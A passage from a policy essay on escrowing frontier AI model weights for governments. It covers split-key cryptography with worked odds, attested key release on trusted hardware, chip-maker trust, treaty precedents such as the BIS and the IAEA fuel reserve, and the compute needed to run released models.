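The developer could encrypt the weights before depositing them and split the decryption key among several holders. The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, produces *n* shares of the key. Any *k* shares can be used to rebuild the key, and anyone with fewer learns nothing about it.

With a threshold of three, the method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola and two do not. To split the number 7 among five holders, the developer could use the curve *y* = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*², with the 3 and the 2 chosen at random. The holders receive the curve's values at *x* = 1 to 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. The first three holders can recover the secret, the value at *x* = 0, by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. The first two alone could draw a parabola through their points for any secret. A real key is a number of up to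 78 digits. The arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, as hours do on a clock, so two shares don't even narrow the range of possible keys.

Suppose that each of five holders has a 10 per cent chance of giving in to someone who wants the weights early, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least three give in is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856,

or about 0.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single holder. Blocking a release also takes three holders, because if only two refuse, the other three can still rebuild the key. With the same 10 per cent chance of giving in to pressure to refuse, a block is therefore just as unlikely. Other thresholds reduce one danger by increasing the other.

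| Shares needed to rebuild the key | Chance of an early release | Holders needed to block a release | Chance of a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 5 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 4 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 2 | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1 | 41% |

A developer would probably argue for a threshold of four and a government for two. A holder that goes bankrupt or loses its share in a fire has the same effect as one that refuses, which is a reason not to set the threshold too high. The parties should also be cautious about holding shares themselves. If the developer held one and refused to use it during a cut-off, refusals by only two of the other four holders would block the release, and the chance of that is 5.2 per cent.

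All these figures assume that the holders are independent, but holders under the same state's law would not be. If three of the five were under one state's law, that state alone could rebuild the key or block its use. If there were a 10 per cent chance that it would do so, the risk would be 10 per cent, the same as with a single holder. With two holders in the same state, the risk would be 2.8 per cent, more than three times the figure for five separate states.

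*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese system that links AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to their legal owners. One government body knows the owners' identities, and another knows which AI agent belongs to which coded identity. He, Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the Chinese state can compel both bodies, but argue that doing so leaves a procedural record at two institutions, which a purely cryptographic split might not. Holders of key shares could create a similar record by reporting every demand to one another, where the law allows it.

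For American weights, at least three of the five key holders should have little business in the United States, and preferably a home state that would support them. Choosing holders in five different countries is not enough, because under an order like the one in June, every holder could be breaking American law by taking part in a release. Splitting the key helps only if each holder is more likely than not to do its duty. If each had an 80 per cent chance of obeying the American order, a single holder would release the weights 20 per cent of the time, but at least three of five would do so only about 6 per cent of the time.

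A split key also lets the parties keep copies of the encrypted file in several places, including the beneficiary's own territory, because no one can decrypt it alone. A government may value this more than the improved odds. A foreign state could no longer defeat the escrow by seizing a disk, and it would hardly matter if an escrow agent erased its copy. American lawyers would have to check whether sending the file abroad still avoided a licence, because the exception for encrypted technology requires that no third party can decrypt it, and three of the holders together could.

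The developer can avoid issuing new shares for each new model by encrypting the model's key with a public key whose private counterpart is already split among the five holders. Release is more difficult, because somebody has to combine the shares and could copy the private key. Cryptographic methods exist that let each holder do part of the decryption separately, so that the private key never exists in one place. But the weights still have to be readable on the machine that runs the model, so the developer would also want some control over that machine.

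### Machines that prove what they are running

Attested key release gives the key only to a machine that can prove what hardware it has and what software it is running. The process, which Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out for companies that run models on their customers' premises, would work like this in an escrow:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and approves one version of the software that serves the model. It also writes a policy listing that version and the permitted hardware.
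2. The government starts the software on its own machine inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to look into.
3. A key broker, the service that guards the key, sends the machine a random number that is valid only once.
4. The machine's chips return a signed report with that number and a measurement, a kind of hash that identifies the software they have loaded.
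5. A verifier working with the broker traces the signatures back to the chip maker's certificates and compares the measurement with the policy. The random number shows that the report is not an old one that somebody recorded.
6. If everything matches, the broker sends the key in a form that only that machine can open. The machine then decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering prompts.

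The government can use the model on its own premises without having a readable copy of the weights. This meets the developer's main objection to escrow and also means an escrow agent acting as broker could make a release without handing over the file.

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI systems in protected hardware, published an open standard for such arrangements, the Weight Custody Manifest. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE explains it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest identifies the weights and contains the release policy. The model's builder and a custodian sign it, and the custodian runs the key broker. An escrow agent could act as the custodian.

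In Siddique's test of the standard's reference software, the broker released a key to an approved version of the serving program and refused one to an altered version. But the key was a placeholder and the hardware reports were synthetic, so the test checked the broker's rules and not the protection of real weights. The public test suite of 91 checks has the same limitation. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds.

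Under the standard, a machine must regularly renew its permission or stop serving the model and wipe the key. This would make a provisional release possible. In June 2026, a government could have started using the escrowed model in the first week and lost access when normal service returned, without the developer permanently losing control of a copy.

But whoever controls the renewals can also cut the government off. If the developer controls them, its home state can order it to stop renewing, and the government is no better off than before. If a single escrow agent controls them, the state can pressure that agent. The parties could instead use five brokers in different countries and require approval from any three for each renewal. A longer interval between renewals would give the government more time to react to a refusal, but it would also let the government use the model for longer after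 a mistaken release.

If someone found a security flaw in the approved software during a long cut-off, the government's engineers could not simply fix it, because the repaired version would have a different measurement and the broker would refuse it. Nvidia's *Required Capabilities* tells companies to make such systems "fail closed", meaning that a mismatch stops the release. The developer would normally approve the new version, but its home state might now forbid that. The contract should therefore let the custodian and an independent expert approve repairs once a release condition has occurred. That exception would need careful drafting, because a program that secretly exported the weights would pass every check once somebody had approved it.

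### The enclave trial with Anthropic

A trial by Anthropic and the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) suggests that a developer and a government can share control of such a machine. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how the non-profit OpenMined put a model and a set of biology questions in a secure enclave (another name for a trusted execution environment). The institute could not see the model's weights, and Anthropic could not see the questions. Each could refuse any computation, and the enclave produced certificates showing that it had run only code both had approved. Once the model and questions were in place, the evaluation took less than two hours.

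The secrecy was only for practice, because the questions and the model were public. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its largest version has about 1.5 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has almost 1,900 times as many. Beers and Toner think the basic research problems are solved but the largest models will need a lot more engineering.

The trial is a better precedent for testing a deposit than for releasing one. A government could send secret prompts to the deposited model inside an enclave, which would make it harder for a dishonest developer to prepare for the test. The escrow agent's engineers would not need to handle readable weights. In a cut-off, though, a rule that both sides must approve every computation would give the developer a veto, so the government would need the developer's irrevocable approval in advance.

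### Trust in the chip makers

With attested key release, the developer and the government need to trust the escrow agent less, but they have to trust the chip manufacturer. A verifier accepts a machine's report because the machine signed it with a secret key inside the chip and the manufacturer vouches for that key. If the manufacturer vouched for a fake chip, perhaps because its government had ordered it to, the broker could send the decryption key for the weights to an unprotected machine.

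Thieves could do the same by extracting a secret key from a real chip. Pogorelec points out that a valid signature can't show whether the genuine chip or an attacker made it, and that researchers have already demonstrated physical attacks on this kind of hardware. A beneficiary has the machine in its own building and may have a skilled intelligence service, so it is well placed to attempt such an attack. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered how rival states could use enclaves to evaluate each other's models and warned that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

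A developer could ask to have the machine kept in the escrow agent's building, with cameras and seals, and let the government use it over a private line. That would protect the weights better, but the agent's home state could switch off the machine.

The chip makers also create a new way to block a release. Nvidia, AMD and Intel are American companies, and Nvidia's procedure rejects machines whose certificates have been revoked. If the United States ordered a company to revoke the certificates of a particular government's machines, the brokers would refuse those machines the key, even if every broker were abroad. A broker could use an older list of revoked certificates, but it might then trust a chip that thieves had broken into. Attested key release therefore protects an American developer from a foreign government much better than it protects that government from the United States.

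### Treaty or statute

Only states, not these technical measures, can make an otherwise unlawful release lawful. The host state could give the deposit immunity from seizure and court orders, the developer's state could grant a standing export licence for the release, and one of the states involved could indemnify the escrow agent. A statute in the host state would be the quickest to pass, but it could not grant an American export licence, and a later parliament could repeal it. A treaty that included the developer's state would be much stronger.

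States have given a company this kind of protection before. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, Switzerland, opened in 1930 as a company limited by shares, some of which private investors owned until 2001. Its charter, supported by a treaty with Switzerland, protects the bank and the deposits entrusted to it against seizure, confiscation and restrictions on exporting gold, in peace and in war. A similar treaty could protect weights from both a police search and an export ban. But the states that protected the BIS kept it under the control of central banks. Its private shareholders had no votes, so they could not sell control of the bank to whoever they liked.

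Immunity also did not prevent the BIS's worst failure. After Germany occupied Prague in March 1939, the directors of Czechoslovakia's central bank, under German pressure, ordered the BIS to transfer about 23 tonnes of gold to Germany's central bank. The order looked valid, and the BIS carried it out. An escrow agent that only checks whether the right person signed a request could similarly release weights to whoever had taken over the ministry. A treaty should let the holders refuse instructions that a government gives under occupation or after a coup.

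The developer's state would have to give up some control, but American policy has been moving towards tighter control. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, presents the June order as part of a shift in which decisions about access move from open politics to national security. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, before the July summit in Ankara, that the US government decides which allies can use the most cyber-capable models, and that the dispute would be confined to informal talks.

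The United States has commercial reasons to offer more certainty, though. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argues that unpredictable interruptions push foreign governments and companies towards cheaper Chinese models. It proposes that Congress create a review agency whose decisions the courts could check. Such an agency might grant a standing licence for an ally's deposit, which an official would find harder to revoke with a private letter.

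The United States has also given an ally long-term permission for a dangerous use of American material. In a nuclear agreement that took effect in 1988, it consented in advance to Japan reprocessing American-origin fuel for thirty years, which separates plutonium that could be used in bombs. It kept the right to suspend that consent if it saw a serious threat to its national security. It would probably want the same exception for AI weights, and national security is the reason a government would give for a cut-off.

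A close ally might still find a treaty with this exception worth having, particularly if it required consultation and a reasoned decision before any suspension. The United States could break a simple promise of access by ordering the developer to stop the service, but if the encrypted weights and enough key shares were already abroad, it would need other people's cooperation to cut off access. Because access would then be harder to cut off, Washington might allow deposits only of models a generation old, or use only on attested machines.

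A treaty would leave the escrow firm with little to decide. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) uranium reserve in Kazakhstan shows how such work can be divided. The IAEA owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium there, as a last resort for member states that can't buy reactor fuel because of exceptional circumstances. An agreement with Kazakhstan gives the reserve legal protection, the IAEA decides who may draw on it, and a local industrial plant stores it. The United States paid about a third of the initial cost.

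A treaty on weights would probably give an escrow firm the role that the plant has in the fuel reserve. The firm would guard the vault, test new deposits and keep records, while officials or their chosen expert decided on releases and states paid for large losses. The firm would then be a contractor that the governments could replace. A reserve of weights would be harder to negotiate than a fuel reserve. Several states sell reactor fuel, so no single supplier gives up much by supporting a reserve, whereas the best AI models come from a few companies, mostly in one country.

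### A release cannot be undone

Once a government has readable weights, nobody can be sure of getting every copy back. The NTIA, an American agency that advises the president on telecommunications, makes this point about published weights, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists irreversible spread among the difficulties of managing such models. A government could promise in an escrow contract to delete the weights later, but the developer would have no reliable way to check that it had.

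Ordinary legal remedies come too late to undo a mistaken release. A court could overturn the release on appeal, and a treaty could require the government to apologise and pay, but the government would still know what it had learned from the weights. Safeguards therefore have to come before the release. Attested machines relax this requirement, but only while their protection holds. If someone extracts the weights from one machine, refusing to renew that machine's permission will not stop them from using the copy.

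### The weights need computing power

A government also needs machines that can run the model, and the state that cuts off the model may be able to cut off the machines too. Running large models takes so much hardware and storage that many users have to send their questions to someone else's servers, according to Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026). Their paper, *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, describes a method that hides the questions from the server's owner and lets the user check the answers. But the method is designed for models whose weights are public, so it would not let a government run secret weights on rented machines without exposing them.

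Renting machines would be risky anyway. Advanced chips come from a handful of manufacturers and reach developers through a few cloud companies, and Just Security calls this supply a chokepoint that governments can control. If a beneficiary rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, a single American order could stop both the model and the service meant to run the backup.

Buying chips in advance is safer because nobody has to approve their use every day. The number needed depends on what the government expects the model to do. One installation of a model like Kimi K3, on 8 to 16 chips, might be enough for a small team of security analysts. Fifty installations across a whole government would take 400 to 800 chips, along with electricity, cooling and engineers. The government would also need spare parts, since some chips would fail during a long cut-off and an export ban could stop replacements.

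A country with too few chips could run a smaller model or serve fewer users. It could also try to move the weights to another supplier's chips, but its engineers would have to adapt the serving code. Under attested key release, they would also need a new policy, because the brokers would not release keys to any chip not on the original list.
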